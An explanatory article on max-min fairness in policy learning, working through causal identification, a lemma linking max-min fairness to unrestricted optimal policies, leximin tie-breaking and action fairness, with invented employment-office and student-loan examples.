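# Max-min fairness in policy learning: when maximising the worst-off group's expected value is a useful aim

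## What is max-min fairness for a policy?

Max-min fairness is a criterion for choosing between decision rules that affect several groups of people. It compares the average outcome each group can expect under each rule, and favours the rule whose lowest group average is highest. It began as a way of dividing resources among competing parties. In the 2020s researchers applied it to policy learning, a field between econometrics and machine learning that uses records of past decisions to design rules for future ones.

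A policy here is a rule for deciding who gets what, such as which applicants get a bank loan, which patients get a treatment, or which jobseekers get a place on a training course. Policy learning aims to find rules that make outcomes as good as possible, rather than imitating old decisions and repeating the habits of whoever made them. Because people respond differently, a good rule may assign them differently by characteristics such as gender. *Fairness-Aware and Interpretable Policy Learning* (Bearth, Lechner and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an employment office where women gain more from vocational training and men gain more from computer courses. A rule based only on expected employment would send every woman to vocational training and every man to a computer course.

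Whether that is unfair depends on whether fairness concerns access or results. Someone who cares about access will object that women have no chance of a computer course. Action fairness makes that objection precise by requiring that a policy not use gender and that its recommendations be independent of gender. Max-min fairness is about results, and someone who cares about those may have no complaint, since each group ends up in the programme that does most for it.

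### Policies and group values

Suppose an employment office must decide which applicants to place on a training course. It records some characteristics of each applicant, called covariates and written as X. To keep the arithmetic simple, let X be only whether the applicant has a long or short work history. The office also records gender, which is the sensitive attribute S, the characteristic that defines the groups to be compared. The action A is 1 if the applicant gets a place and 0 otherwise. The outcome Y is the number of months the applicant spends in work over the next two years.

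A policy π is a rule that gives each applicant a probability of getting a place, based on X and S. So π(X,S) lies between 0 and 1, and any value strictly between them means a lottery. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, a review of the econometric work on policy learning, doubts that lotteries have much practical use, because few policymakers would hand out a programme to a whole population by chance. But in 2008 Oregon drew lots to offer public health insurance to low-income adults who had none, and Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel (2023) use the Oregon data in *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data*.

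Every applicant has two potential outcomes: Y(1), the months in work with a place on the course, and Y(0), the months in work without one. The treatment effect for people with given characteristics is the expected difference between them:

τ(x,s) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x, S = s]

where E stands for an average over the people concerned. Say that half the applicants are women and half are men, and that in each group half have a long work history. Without the course everyone can expect 9 months in work. The course adds 6 months for men with long histories and 8 for men with short ones. It adds 2 months for women with long histories, but it costs women with short histories 4 months, perhaps because attendance keeps them from jobs they would otherwise have taken. (The figures are invented.)

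The policy value is the expected outcome over the whole population if the office follows the policy:

V(π) = E[π(X,S)Y(1) + (1 − π(X,S))Y(0)]

Each person's outcome with the course counts in proportion to the chance of getting a place, and the outcome without it counts for the rest. The group value is the same average taken within one group only:

V_s(π) = E[π(X,S)Y(1) + (1 − π(X,S))Y(0) | S = s]

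V(π) is the average of the group values, weighted by each group's share of the population. If the office places exactly the applicants with long work histories, half the women expect 11 months and half expect 9, so the women's group value is 10. Half the men expect 15 months and half expect 9, so the men's group value is 12. The policy value is 11.

It helps to split a group value into two pieces:

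V_s(π) = E[Y(0) | S = s] + E[π(X,S)τ(X,S) | S = s]

The term with Y(0) is the value the group would have with no course, and no policy can change it. A group that started far behind can therefore have the lowest value even under a policy that helps it a great deal. If the women in this example had started from 3 months instead of 9, with the same treatment effects, their group would have the lower value under every possible policy. Max-min fairness would then mean choosing the policy with the highest value for women.

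The choice of Y matters just as much and is easy to overlook. *Fair Off-Policy Learning from Observational Data* (Frauen, Melnychuk and Feuerriegel, 2024), the published version of the 2023 paper, gives a lending example in which Y is the lender's profit. The group value is then what the bank earns on a group's applicants, and raising the lowest one means earning more from the least profitable group. Few people would call that fair to the group. In a second example, on student loans, Y is the change in the student's salary, so max-min fairness has its usual meaning. The mathematics is the same in both cases, so whoever sets up the problem has to make sure that Y measures something good for the people who receive the decision.

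### What past decisions can reveal

The formula for V(π) contains both potential outcomes of every applicant, but the office's records hold only one. For someone who took the course, the office knows Y(1), but nobody can ever observe how that person would have fared without it. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference.

Comparing people who took the course with people who did not doesn't solve this problem. Caseworkers may have picked applicants who were likely to find work anyway, which would make the course look better than it is. Three assumptions that are standard in causal inference together solve the problem.

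Consistency means that the recorded outcome is the potential outcome for the action the person received: Y = Y(A). It fails if "the course" was a six-week programme in the records but will be a two-day one next year. It also fails if one person's place changes another person's prospects, for instance when trained applicants take vacancies that untrained ones would have filled. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) needs a more elaborate set-up because it concerns environmental policies, where an intervention in one place affects deaths in others.

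Positivity means that people of every kind had some chance of receiving the action and some chance of not receiving it: 0 < P(A = 1 | X = x, S = s) < 1. If caseworkers never placed women with short work histories, the records contain no evidence of how the course affects them, so the value of a policy that places them is unknown. A randomised trial secures positivity by design, while ordinary administrative records may violate it. Requiring only a chance above zero is not much use in practice. As Opocher explains, guarantees for learned policies usually require the chance of either action to stay above some floor, and in a standard result the bound on the expected loss from learning the policy is inversely proportional to that floor.

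The last assumption is no unmeasured confounding, which means that Y(0) and Y(1) are independent of A given X and S. Among people with the same X and S, whether someone received the action is unrelated to how they would have fared with or without it.

With these in hand the argument takes two steps. Take men with short work histories and ask for their average Y(1). Since there is no unmeasured confounding, the men in this category who took the course are representative of all men in it, so

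E[Y(1) | X = x, S = s] = E[Y(1) | A = 1, X = x, S = s].

By consistency, Y(1) on the right-hand side is simply the outcome in the records, so the quantity equals E[Y | A = 1, X = x, S = s]. Positivity ensures that there are such men to average over. The same reasoning with A = 0 gives the average of Y(0). Write μ₁(x,s) and μ₀(x,s) for the two recorded averages, and the policy value becomes

V(π) = E[π(X,S)μ₁(X,S) + (1 − π(X,S))μ₀(X,S)]

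in which everything is either in the data or chosen by the office. Conditioning on S = s does the same for the group value. Turning the formula into a good estimate from limited data takes more work, and several estimators compete for the job.

None of this requires the old decisions to have been fair, and Frauen and colleagues explicitly allow for discrimination in them. But if caseworkers favoured men, the analyst must condition on gender. The 2023 version of their paper states positivity and no unmeasured confounding given X alone, and the 2024 version adds S. Suppose caseworkers placed nine in ten men with short work histories on the course, and one in ten women with short work histories. An analyst who ignores gender finds that short-history applicants who took the course averaged 15.8 months in work (nine parts men at 17, one part women at 5), against 9 for those who did not. The course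 seems to add 6.8 months. Its true average effect for short-history applicants is a gain of 2 months, and for the women among them it is a loss of 4.

Conditioning on S does not correct for unrecorded factors. If caseworkers responded to an applicant's motivation in the interview but did not record it, the estimated group values will be wrong, and no check on the same records can rule this out. The errors may also differ between women and men, which is a particular problem for max-min fairness because the criterion depends on which group has the lowest value.

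### From dividing resources to choosing policies

The idea of judging an arrangement by its worst-off member is much older than policy learning. In social choice theory, the study of how a society should choose between alternatives, the egalitarian rule picks the alternative that gives the worst-off individual the highest utility. It is often called Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls. Operations researchers took up the same rule for problems in which a central decision-maker divides something scarce among self-interested parties. In *The Price of Fairness*, Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) defined the price of fairness as the share of total utility that a fair allocation gives up compared with the allocation that maximises the total. For a broad family of problems, they worked out how large this share can be under max-min fairness and one other fairness rule.

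Frauen and colleagues drew on this literature and adapted the rule to policies that one learns from observational data, meaning records of decisions that nobody randomised. In place of the parties they put the groups that S defines, and in place of a party's utility they put the group value. In the 2023 version they wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had made this move before. Bearth and colleagues point to earlier work by Tan, Qi, Seymour and Tang from 2022, which also used a max-min criterion across sensitive groups, so the priority is doubtful. The definition is clean all the same. A policy satisfies max-min fairness if it solves

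maximise, over all policies π in Π, the minimum over s of V_s(π).

For each policy in Π, we compute every group's value and keep the smallest. We then choose a policy for which this smallest value is largest. Several policies can share that largest minimum, and all of them satisfy the definition. For example, group values of 10 and 12 rank equally with 10 and 16. The leximin rule, a stricter version from social choice theory, breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest values.

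The max-min policy is defined only relative to a permitted class Π, the set of policies that the decision-maker is willing or allowed to use. A law may forbid the use of gender, an office may have few places to give, or its staff may want a rule they can read, such as a short decision tree. Another reason to restrict the class is that a very flexible one is harder to learn from a limited sample. A learned policy can be judged against the best policy in the class or the best policy of any kind. To choose between these benchmarks, Opocher suggests asking what one would do with unlimited resources. If the policymaker would still choose from the class, because they accept nothing else, then the best policy in the class is the right benchmark.

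### Three aims, three choices

Max-min fairness has two alternatives. Ordinary policy learning maximises the policy value V(π) without considering groups separately. Equal-value fairness chooses the policy with the highest policy value among those whose group values differ by at most a set amount, α. Frauen and colleagues call this envy-free fairness, a term from resource allocation, where a division is envy-free if no party would prefer someone else's share. Their criterion compares group averages instead, so "equal-value" describes it better.

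Suppose the employment office has only three policies to choose from: give everyone a place, give places to applicants with long work histories, or give no one a place. If the permitted difference is one month, each aim leads to a different policy.

| Policy | Women's group value | Men's group value | Policy value | Lowest group value | Difference | Aim that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
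| Place everyone | 8 | 16 | 12 | 8 | 8 | Highest policy value |
| Place those with long work histories | 10 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 2 | Max-min fairness |
| Place no one | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 0 | Equal-value fairness, α = 1 |

Placing everyone produces the most months in work overall, but it raises the men's average by 7 months and lowers the women's by 1. Max-min fairness reduces the policy value from 12 months to 11, a price of fairness of about 8 per cent, and raises the lower group value from 8 to 10. Equal-value fairness reduces the policy value by a quarter. It also depends heavily on α, the permitted difference between the groups. With α at two months it would select the same policy as max-min fairness, and at eight months it would select placing everyone. Max-min fairness has no such parameter and allows any gap between the groups as long as closing it would not help the worse-off group.

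Placing no one is an odd recommendation here, since both groups would do better if the office placed the applicants with long histories. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic (2020) rule out such choices by considering only policies where neither group can gain without a loss to the other, then picking the fairest of those. Researchers still use the gap between group values to measure fairness. In simulations for environmental policies, *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* reports both groups' values and the absolute difference between them, and the learning method is designed to keep that difference small.

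All of these aims need someone to name the groups in advance. *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare* (2025) drops the groups and looks at individuals, maximising the average outcome among the worst-off share of the whole population, say the lowest tenth. (Here α is the size of that share, not the permitted difference above.) This aim is closer to the original egalitarian rule, which was about individuals. A group average can hide large differences between its members. Under the policy that places everyone, the women's value of 8 combines women who expect 11 months in work with women who expect 5.

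The table also shows that the max-min fair policy depends on the permitted class. If the office could only run the course for everyone or close it, the max-min fair policy would be to close it, because women average 9 months without the course and 8 with it. If the office may select by work history, the max-min fair policy is to place applicants with long histories. If it may also use gender, it can place all the men and only those women with long work histories, leaving out just the women whom the course would set back. Women then average 10 months and men 16, for a policy value of 13. No policy of any kind gives either group a higher average, so this one has the highest policy value and also satisfies max-min fairness, and the two aims no longer conflict.

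## Why can an ordinary optimal policy already satisfy it?

The employment office's last policy was best for women and also best for men. That did not depend on the invented figures. If policies may use both X and S and are not otherwise restricted, some policy gives every group the highest average that group can reach. Frauen and colleagues proved a result to this effect (Lemma 1 in the 2023 version of their paper, Lemma 4.4 in the 2024 version) and concluded from it that max-min fairness is useful only in combination with action fairness.

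### The lemma and its proof

An unrestricted optimal policy is one with the highest policy value among all policies that may use both X and S. The lemma says:

If Π contains every policy π(X,S) with values between 0 and 1, then some policy in Π is both max-min fair and an unrestricted optimal policy.

The proof rests on the fact that women's group value depends on how the policy treats women and on nothing else. A policy that takes gender as an input is really two rules, one for women and one for men, and the office can change either without touching the other. So it can look for each group's best rule separately. Of the two terms that make up a group value, a policy can change only E[π(X,s)τ(X,s) | S = s]. Since π(x,s) lies between 0 and 1, the product π(x,s)τ(x,s) can be at most τ(x,s) where the treatment effect is positive, and at most 0 where it is negative. A policy reaches both limits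 if it acts exactly where the effect is positive:

π*(x,s) = 1 if τ(x,s) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

No policy can give group s more than this one does. For every policy π and every group s, therefore,

V_s(π) ≤ V_s(π*).

Both halves of the lemma follow from this inequality. For max-min fairness, let t be the group with the lowest value under π*. Under any other policy π, the lowest group value is at most V_t(π), which is at most V_t(π*). So no policy has a higher minimum than π*. For the policy value, multiply the inequality by each group's share of the population and add up:

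V(π) = Σ P(S = s)V_s(π) ≤ Σ P(S = s)V_s(π*) = V(π*)

So π* has the highest policy value as well.

The groups' shares do not affect the choice of π*. Whether women are half of the applicants or one in a thousand, the policy with the highest overall average is still the best one for them, because treating them worse would not benefit anyone else.

### The student-loan example

Frauen and colleagues illustrate their criteria with an invented population of student-loan applicants. The covariate X is the applicant's grade average, low or high, and S is gender. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant's salary rises as a result of the study programme, 0 if it stays the same and −1 if it falls. Women make up a fifth of the applicants, and half of each gender has high grades.

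| Applicants | Share of all applicants | Expected outcome with a loan | Expected outcome without | Treatment effect | Loan under π* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, low grades | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Women, high grades | 0.1 | −1 | 1 | −2 | No |
| Men, low grades | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | −1 | No |
| Men, high grades | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |

Only men with high grades gain from a loan, so π* lends to all of them and to nobody else. The women's group value is then ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1. Men with low grades expect 1 without a loan and men with high grades expect 1 with a loan, so the men's group value is also 1. No outcome can be higher than 1, so no policy could give either group a higher value.

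The appendix to both versions of the paper gives each group a value of 2, which is impossible for an average of numbers that never exceed 1. The derivation adds the outcomes of applicants with low and high grades without weighting each by one half. This doubles every group's value under every policy, so the ranking of policies stays the same and π* is still the right choice. The error matters to anyone who reuses the formulas for equal-value fairness, because a permitted difference of 1 in them is really a difference of one half.

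Since both groups happen to have the same value in this example, π* also satisfies equal-value fairness, however small the permitted difference. In the employment office, the best values are 10 months for women and 16 for men. With a permitted difference of one month, equal-value fairness would require limiting men to 11 months by withholding places from them, although no woman would gain. The lemma has no counterpart for equal-value fairness, because raising one group's value can make a policy less acceptable under that criterion.

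### Ties, and how leximin breaks them

The lemma promises only that some policy meets both aims. With finitely many groups, each a positive share of the population, a stronger statement holds: every unrestricted optimal policy is max-min fair. Take any such policy π. Its policy value equals that of π*, so

Σ P(S = s)[V_s(π*) − V_s(π)] = 0.

No bracket is negative, by the inequality above, and every share is positive. The sum can therefore be zero only if every bracket is zero, so π gives every group its best value.

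The condition on group sizes is needed. If S were age measured to any number of decimals, a policy could treat people of one exact age badly, which would reduce the lowest group value without changing the policy value. The 2023 version of the paper doesn't restrict S, while the 2024 version makes it discrete.

A policy can come very close to the highest policy value and still be far from max-min fair. The same sum shows that if a policy's value falls short of the best by ε, group s can fall short of its own best by as much as ε divided by the group's share. Placing everyone on the employment office's course gives a policy value of 12 months, one less than π*. The whole loss falls on women, who are half of the applicants, so they lose two months each. For a group that is 1 per cent of the population, the loss could be a hundred times the shortfall in the overall average.

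A max-min fair policy, however, need not be optimal. Suppose the best value for one group is 1 and for the other is 5. The lowest group value cannot exceed 1, so any policy that gives the first group 1 and the second group anything from 1 to 5 is max-min fair. In the employment office, women can average at most 10 months. If the office trains the women with long work histories and, among the men, only a randomly chosen quarter of those with short histories, men average 9 + ½ × ¼ × 8 = 10 months. This policy is max-min fair, even though the men could average 16 without lowering the women's average.

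The usual fix is the leximin rule, which breaks ties in the lowest group value by comparing the next-lowest, then the one after that, and so on. For example, group values of 1 and 5 beat 1 and 3, which beat 1 and 1. In welfare economics, Sen (1974) set out both the maximin rule and this lexicographic version for the problem of dividing a cake.

Neither version is quite what John Rawls had in mind. Tungodden and Vallentyne (2006), in *Who are the least advantaged?*, explain that people generally read his difference principle, which gives priority to the least advantaged, as leximin, but Rawls meant the total or average benefit to a least advantaged group that includes more than the strictly worst-off individuals. Averaging over a group is closer to that idea than comparing single people, though Rawls's group consists of the disadvantaged, while the groups here are defined by S, which may simply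 be gender.

Under the lemma's conditions, leximin removes all the waste. If a policy gives any group less than its best, its value is lower than that of π* at the first place where their ordered group values differ. With finitely many groups of positive size, the leximin policies are therefore exactly the unrestricted optimal policies, so the repair removes the remaining difference between the aim and ordinary policy learning.

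Another way to break ties is to choose the max-min fair policy with the highest overall average value. In the unrestricted class this again gives π*, but in a restricted class it can select a different policy from leximin. With three groups of equal size, leximin ranks group values of 1, 3 and 4 above values of 1, 2 and 9, although the second set has the higher overall average. In *Lexicographically Fair Learning*, Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021) defend leximin for prediction models, arguing that concern for the disadvantaged should not stop at a single group.

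Diana and colleagues also found that leximin can be unstable. In their example there are three groups and two models. The first model has error rates of 50, 50 and 0 per cent in the three groups, and the second has slightly over 50, 0 and 50 per cent. Leximin selects the first because only that model keeps the highest error to 50 per cent. But if someone overestimates the lowest achievable maximum by a tiny amount, a lottery that uses each model half of the time becomes eligible. Its errors are about 50, 25 and 25 per cent, so the third group's error jumps from 0 to 25. They had to define approximate leximin in a way that tolerates such mistakes. The jump occurs because the groups share a model. In the lemma's setting they do not, so a slightly worse rule for women makes no better rule available to men.

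### What the proof needs

A proof this short depends heavily on its setting. It uses:

- Access to S, because the assembled policy has to apply the right rule to each person. Covariates that reveal S perfectly would serve as well.
- A policy class that contains every combination of one rule per group. Frauen and colleagues allow all policies, which is more than the argument needs. An office that wanted short decision trees could still give each group the best value that a short tree can achieve, provided it could use one tree for women and another for men.
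- No shared budget. A place for a man must not use up a place that a woman could have had.
- No effect of one person's action on another person's outcome. Otherwise women's group value would depend on the men's rule too.
- One outcome for both purposes. The policy value averages the very group values that max-min fairness compares. A bank that maximises its profit but judges fairness by its borrowers' salaries has two sets of group values, and the best rule for one set may be a poor rule for the other.
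- Known treatment effects. The policy π* depends on the sign of τ(x,s), and an office that has to estimate it from a few dozen records will get some signs wrong.

Action fairness breaks the proof by removing access to S, but the proof can also fail at any of the other points. The claim that max-min fairness "only yields a useful fairness notion" together with action fairness is therefore stronger than the lemma supports. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the 2024 version, in which Frauen and colleagues recommend max-min fairness for distributing a given pool of items and mention emergency services as a use. A given pool is a shared budget, and the lemma assumes there is none.

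### Is the criterion at fault?

In the loan example, the ordinary optimal policy gives every loan to a man and still meets the fairness criterion. A loan would lower women's expected salaries, so the policy doesn't leave women worse off than they need be. A critic might still call the criterion defective because the ordinary optimum meets it automatically, but the objection would have to be about women's access to loans rather than their expected salaries.

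The groups in the lemma do not compete, because π* gives every group its highest value at once. This policy therefore maximises the minimum group value, the sum of the group values, and any other quantity that never falls when a group's value rises.

*Maximin Relative Improvement* (Han, Banerjee and Sun, 2026) makes the same point by treating groups that must share one prediction model as parties to a negotiation. Each group has an ideal point, the best performance it could get from a model chosen for it alone. Several fairness rules are then classical bargaining solutions. One maximises the lowest performance, another minimises the largest shortfall from the ideal, and a third, which Han and colleagues favour, maximises the smallest share of the possible improvement that any group receives.

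These rules can disagree sharply. Han and colleagues used survey data from 2018 to predict the incomes of white and non-white workers in North Dakota from age, with one model for both groups. Minimising the largest shortfall gave non-white workers 82 per cent of the improvement possible for them over a simple average. White workers got −74 per cent, meaning that the model's predictions for them were worse than the simple average. The rule based on shares gave each group 57 per cent. If each group could have its own model, both would get 100 per cent and the result would satisfy all of these rules. The rules differ in how they trade one group's losses against another's gains, and under the lemma's conditions no such trade-off is needed.

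The lemma shows that calling an unrestricted optimal policy max-min fair adds nothing to the fact that it is optimal, but this is no reason to reject max-min fairness as an aim. The ties, however, are a weakness in the definition, even when groups compete.

### The same result for prediction models

Machine-learning researchers had already encountered this result in prediction problems, where a model estimates an outcome instead of choosing an action. A group's risk is its average prediction error by some measure, and a model is minimax fair if its highest group risk is as low as possible.

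Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, worked out the best model for any set of weights μ_a that says how much each group a should count. For two common measures of error, and with unlimited data and no limit on the class of models, the best prediction for someone with features x is

h(x) = Σ μ_a p(x|a)p(y|x,a) / Σ μ_a p(x|a)

where p(x|a) is how common the features are in group a, and p(y|x,a) gives the probabilities of the outcomes for members of that group with those features. The formula averages the predictions that would suit each group best. If the features reveal the group, only one group has any members with features x, so every other term vanishes and the weight μ_a cancels. What remains is p(y|x,a), the best prediction for that group. It no longer matters whose errors count for most, and the whole range of trade-offs between groups shrinks to what Martinez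 and colleagues call the Utopia point, where each group has its lowest possible risk.

The trade-offs also disappear if the outcome is independent of the group given the features, since the best prediction for given features is then the same in every group. The groups' risks can still differ in either case, because one group's outcomes may be harder to predict, much as women and men in the employment office have different best values.

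The result closest to the lemma is in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?* (Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2023). Empirical risk minimisation is ordinary training, which chooses the model with the lowest average error on the training data. Singh and colleagues proved that such a model is best for each group separately, and hence both leximin and minimax fair on those data, if the features reveal the group and the class of models allows one model to be used for one group and a second for the rest. Their proof is the lemma's argument in reverse. If the trained model were not the best for some group, using a better model for that group and keeping the trained model for the rest would lower the overall error, which contradicts its being as low as possible.

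The theorem helps explain why, in experiments, minimax training often did no better for the worst-served group than ordinary training of a flexible model. Singh and colleagues point out that even in the results of Martinez and colleagues, the gains from minimax training were small except where the groups depended on the outcome.

Martinez and colleagues divided intensive-care patients into eight groups by age, ethnicity and whether the patient died. The model had to predict death, so the group could not be determined from its inputs. Compared with ordinary training, minimax training raised accuracy in the worst-served group from 19.0 to 72.6 per cent but lowered average accuracy from 89.5 to 76.2 per cent. In a test on income data with gender as the group, minimax training of a simple linear model raised the worst-served group's accuracy only from 80.5 to 81.0 per cent. Gender was not an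 input to that model, so the theorem does not strictly apply, though the other inputs may have carried much of the same information.

Anyone who knows the groups can also train a separate model for each, which satisfies minimax fairness directly, as *Minimax Group Fairness* (2020) notes. There are still good reasons to want a single model. A small group may have too few records to train its own model, while a shared model can also learn from other groups' records. Groups such as women and the over-fifties overlap, so separate models would have to cover every combination, with fewer records for each. And in fields such as credit and insurance, the law may forbid models from using the protected attribute. A lender under such a law cannot build π* from one rule for women and another for men, so it needs a single rule for both.

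## What does action fairness require, and when does it set groups against each other?

Frauen and colleagues define a policy as action fair if it is not a function of the sensitive attribute S and its recommendations, π(X), are statistically independent of S. If S is gender, the first condition, blindness, means that the same rule applies to women and men.

Under a blind policy, a woman and a man with the same covariates have the same chance of receiving the action, so π(x,s) = π(x). Independence requires the recommendations to have the same distribution among women as among men. If a tenth of the men have a 90 per cent chance of a loan, so must a tenth of the women.

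Neither blindness nor independence implies the other. An employment office that places everyone with a long work history is blind to gender. But if 60 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women had long histories, men would be twice as likely to get a place, so independence would fail. An office could instead rank women and men separately and place the top fifth of each. Its recommendations would be independent of gender, but the policy would not be blind, because the office would have to know each applicant's gender to pick the right ranking. A lottery that gives everyone the same chance satisfies both conditions, so at least one action-fair policy always exists.

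Researchers also use "action fairness" to mean blindness alone or independence alone. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has two versions of action fairness, one of which is just blindness. Bearth and colleagues mean only independence, and their final rule uses a separate decision tree for each group, so it is not blind. The 2023 version of Frauen and colleagues' paper described the aim as giving the same action to people with different S "but otherwise equal characteristics", which is blindness, although its formal definition already contained both halves. The 2024 version removed that description from the passage leading up to the definition but kept it in the introduction.

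The two halves also have different justifications. Blindness is often a legal requirement. *To Split or Not to Split* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) points out that treating people differently by a sensitive attribute can be illegal in hiring, but can be legal and ethical in health care if it makes predictions more accurate. The usual argument for independence is that a blind rule may not give groups equal access.

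### Demographic parity

Frauen and colleagues call action fairness the equivalent of demographic parity, which requires a model's predictions to be independent of the sensitive attribute S. Strictly, only the independence requirement in action fairness corresponds to demographic parity, because a model can satisfy demographic parity while taking S as an input.

For yes-or-no decisions, independence means equal rates, with the same share of each group receiving the action. With lotteries, it can mean either equal rates or the same distribution of chances in each group. Suppose every woman has a 50 per cent chance of a loan, while half the men are certain to get one and the other half are certain not to. This policy satisfies equal rates, because half of each group gets a loan. But it violates the requirement that π(X) be independent of S, because the chances are distributed differently among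 women and men.

The stricter version resembles demographic parity for numerical predictions, since π(X) is a number. *Demographic Parity Tails for Regression* (2026) proposes a relaxation in which predictions must be independent of the sensitive attribute only above some threshold. This would suit cases such as subsidised housing, where only applicants near the top of the ranking have a chance of getting anything, and it reduces accuracy less than requiring full independence.

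### Proxies

Deleting gender from the records may not be enough for action fairness. Frauen and colleagues warn that other covariates may act as proxies, meaning that they carry information about S. For example, income is often a proxy for gender, so a policy that lends only to people with high incomes may approve far more men than women even though it doesn't use gender.

One remedy is to keep only the covariates that are unrelated to S, but Bearth and colleagues consider this too restrictive in practice because so many characteristics are correlated. Like Frauen and colleagues, they instead transform the covariates to remove as much information about S as possible while keeping as much other information as they can.

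Checking covariates one at a time can miss a proxy formed by several of them together. Suppose half of each gender is under 40. The women under 40 all have long work histories and the older women all have short ones, while for men it is the other way round. Age and work history each have the same distribution among women and men, but together they reveal everyone's gender. Bearth and colleagues acknowledge that their method has this gap, because they adjust each covariate separately in their application.

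Bian and colleagues' second version of action fairness uses causal reasoning to deal with proxies. In their example, a woman called Nancy has a test score of 59. Had she been a man, the effects of gender on her life would have led to a score of 50. An admission rule is fair in this sense if Nancy's chance of admission with 59 equals the chance she would have had as a man with 50. A gender-blind rule that admits people on their scores would generally be unfair by this definition. Applying the definition requires a strong assumption about what Nancy's score would have been as a man, which nobody can observe.

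Designing a blind policy still requires data on gender, even though the finished policy never uses it, because the treatment effects τ(x,s) and the group values both depend on S. According to *Minimax Group Fairness*, one advantage of minimax training is that the finished model doesn't need protected attributes as inputs.

### The loan example with one rule for both genders

In the student-loan example, half of each gender has high grades. Grades therefore give no information about gender, and every blind policy based on them also satisfies independence. A loan lowers the expected outcome of every applicant with low grades by 1, so no sensible lender would give them one. The only decision left is the probability b of giving a loan to an applicant with high grades. Among these applicants, a loan lowers a woman's expected outcome by 2 and raises a man's by 1.

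Women with low grades expect 1, and women with high grades expect 1 − 2b. Men with low grades expect 1, and men with high grades expect b. The group values are the averages:

women: 1 − b

men: ½ + b/2

Every increase in b helps men and hurts women. When the lender could use gender, both groups reached a value of 1, but they cannot both reach it under a single rule.

Women are a fifth of the applicants, so the policy value is 0.2(1 − b) + 0.8(½ + b/2) = 0.6 + 0.2b. It is highest at b = 1. The ordinary optimum under action fairness is therefore to lend to everyone with high grades, which gives women a value of 0, men a value of 1 and the whole population 0.8. Max-min fairness raises b only until the two group values meet:

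1 − b = ½ + b/2, so b = 1/3.

Each applicant with high grades then has a one in three chance of a loan, and both groups have a value of 2/3. (Frauen and colleagues' second lemma gives conditions under which the two values must be equal.)

| Chance of a loan with high grades | Women's group value | Men's group value | Policy value if 20% are women | Policy value if 50% are women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
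| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.75 |
| 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The last column shows how much the ordinary optimum depends on the make-up of the population. If p is the share of women, the policy value is

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)(½ + b/2) = (1 + p)/2 + b(1 − 3p)/2.

The average value across all applicants rises with b when p, women's share of the applicants, is below a third, and falls when p is above a third. Lending lowers the value for each woman with high grades by twice as much as it raises the value for each man with high grades, so the two effects cancel when there are twice as many men. If women went from 33 to 34 per cent of the applicants, the ordinary optimum would switch from lending to everyone with high grades to lending to nobody. Women's group value would rise from 0 to 1 and men's would fall from 1 to 0.5, although nothing about any individual applicant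 had changed.

The max-min policy stays at b = 1/3 as p changes, because neither group's value depends on p. In *Fair Policy Targeting*, Viviano and Bradic object that ordinary welfare maximisation favours the majority. This matters a great deal when both groups share a rule, but it would not matter under the conditions of the first lemma, where the best policy for one group took nothing from the other.

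### Effects of opposite sign

Grades were a problem in this example because a loan helps men with high grades but harms women with high grades. Blindness creates a trade-off for max-min fairness to resolve only if the same kind of conflict between groups occurs in at least some cases.

To see why, write out the group value under a blind policy, for covariates with finitely many values:

V_s(π) = E[Y(0) | S = s] + Σ P(X = x | S = s) π(x)τ(x,s)

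where the sum runs over all values x. The decision-maker can choose π(x) separately for each x. If the treatment effect at x is positive or zero in every group where x occurs, then π(x) = 1 is best for all of those groups. If it is negative or zero in all of them, π(x) = 0 is best. Suppose every value of x belongs to one of these two kinds. Making the best choice at each x gives a blind policy under which every group has the same value as under π*, the unrestricted optimum. No policy can do better for any group, so this policy is max-min fair and also has the highest policy value, exactly as in the first lemma.

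The groups conflict only if some covariate values x occur in both groups and the action helps one group and harms the other at those values. No policy can then give both groups their best value, because one group needs π(x) = 1 and the other needs π(x) = 0.

A difference in the size of the effect is not enough to set groups against each other. In the employment office, the course adds 6 months for men with long work histories and 2 for women with long histories, so giving a place to everyone with a long history suits both groups. The groups conflict over short histories, where the course adds 8 months for men but subtracts 4 for women.

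Ignoring group membership harms the worst-served group more readily in prediction than in policy learning. Wang and colleagues compared how well that group can do under the best blind classifier and under separate classifiers for each group. With unlimited data, the gap is largest when the groups have similar features but different outcome probabilities. If the features have the same distribution in both groups, and error means the average distance from the true probability, blindness raises the worst-served group's error by exactly half the average difference between the groups' probabilities. Suppose people in one group are always 40 percentage points more likely to repay a loan than people with the same features in the other group. Then a blind classifier must be off by at least 20 points for one of the groups. In policy learning, such a difference does no harm unless it changes whether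 the action is worthwhile.

Wang and colleagues also found the same dependence on group size as in the loan example. Blindness can raise the average error over the whole population by at most the minority's share times the disagreement within the minority. For a minority of 5 per cent and a disagreement of 40 points, the increase is at most 2 points. Someone looking only at the overall average could easily conclude that one model for everybody does no harm.

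Bian and colleagues also distinguish between effects of the same and of opposite sign, but they have a stricter aim, that women and men with the same covariates should have the same expected outcome. A blind policy can achieve this only if neither gender does better than the other both with and without the action. Applicants with high grades meet this condition, since men do better than women with a loan and worse without one, and a one in three chance of a loan gives both genders an expected outcome of 1/3. In the employment office, the only blind policy that equalises expected outcomes is to place no one, although both groups would do better if the office placed the applicants with long histories.

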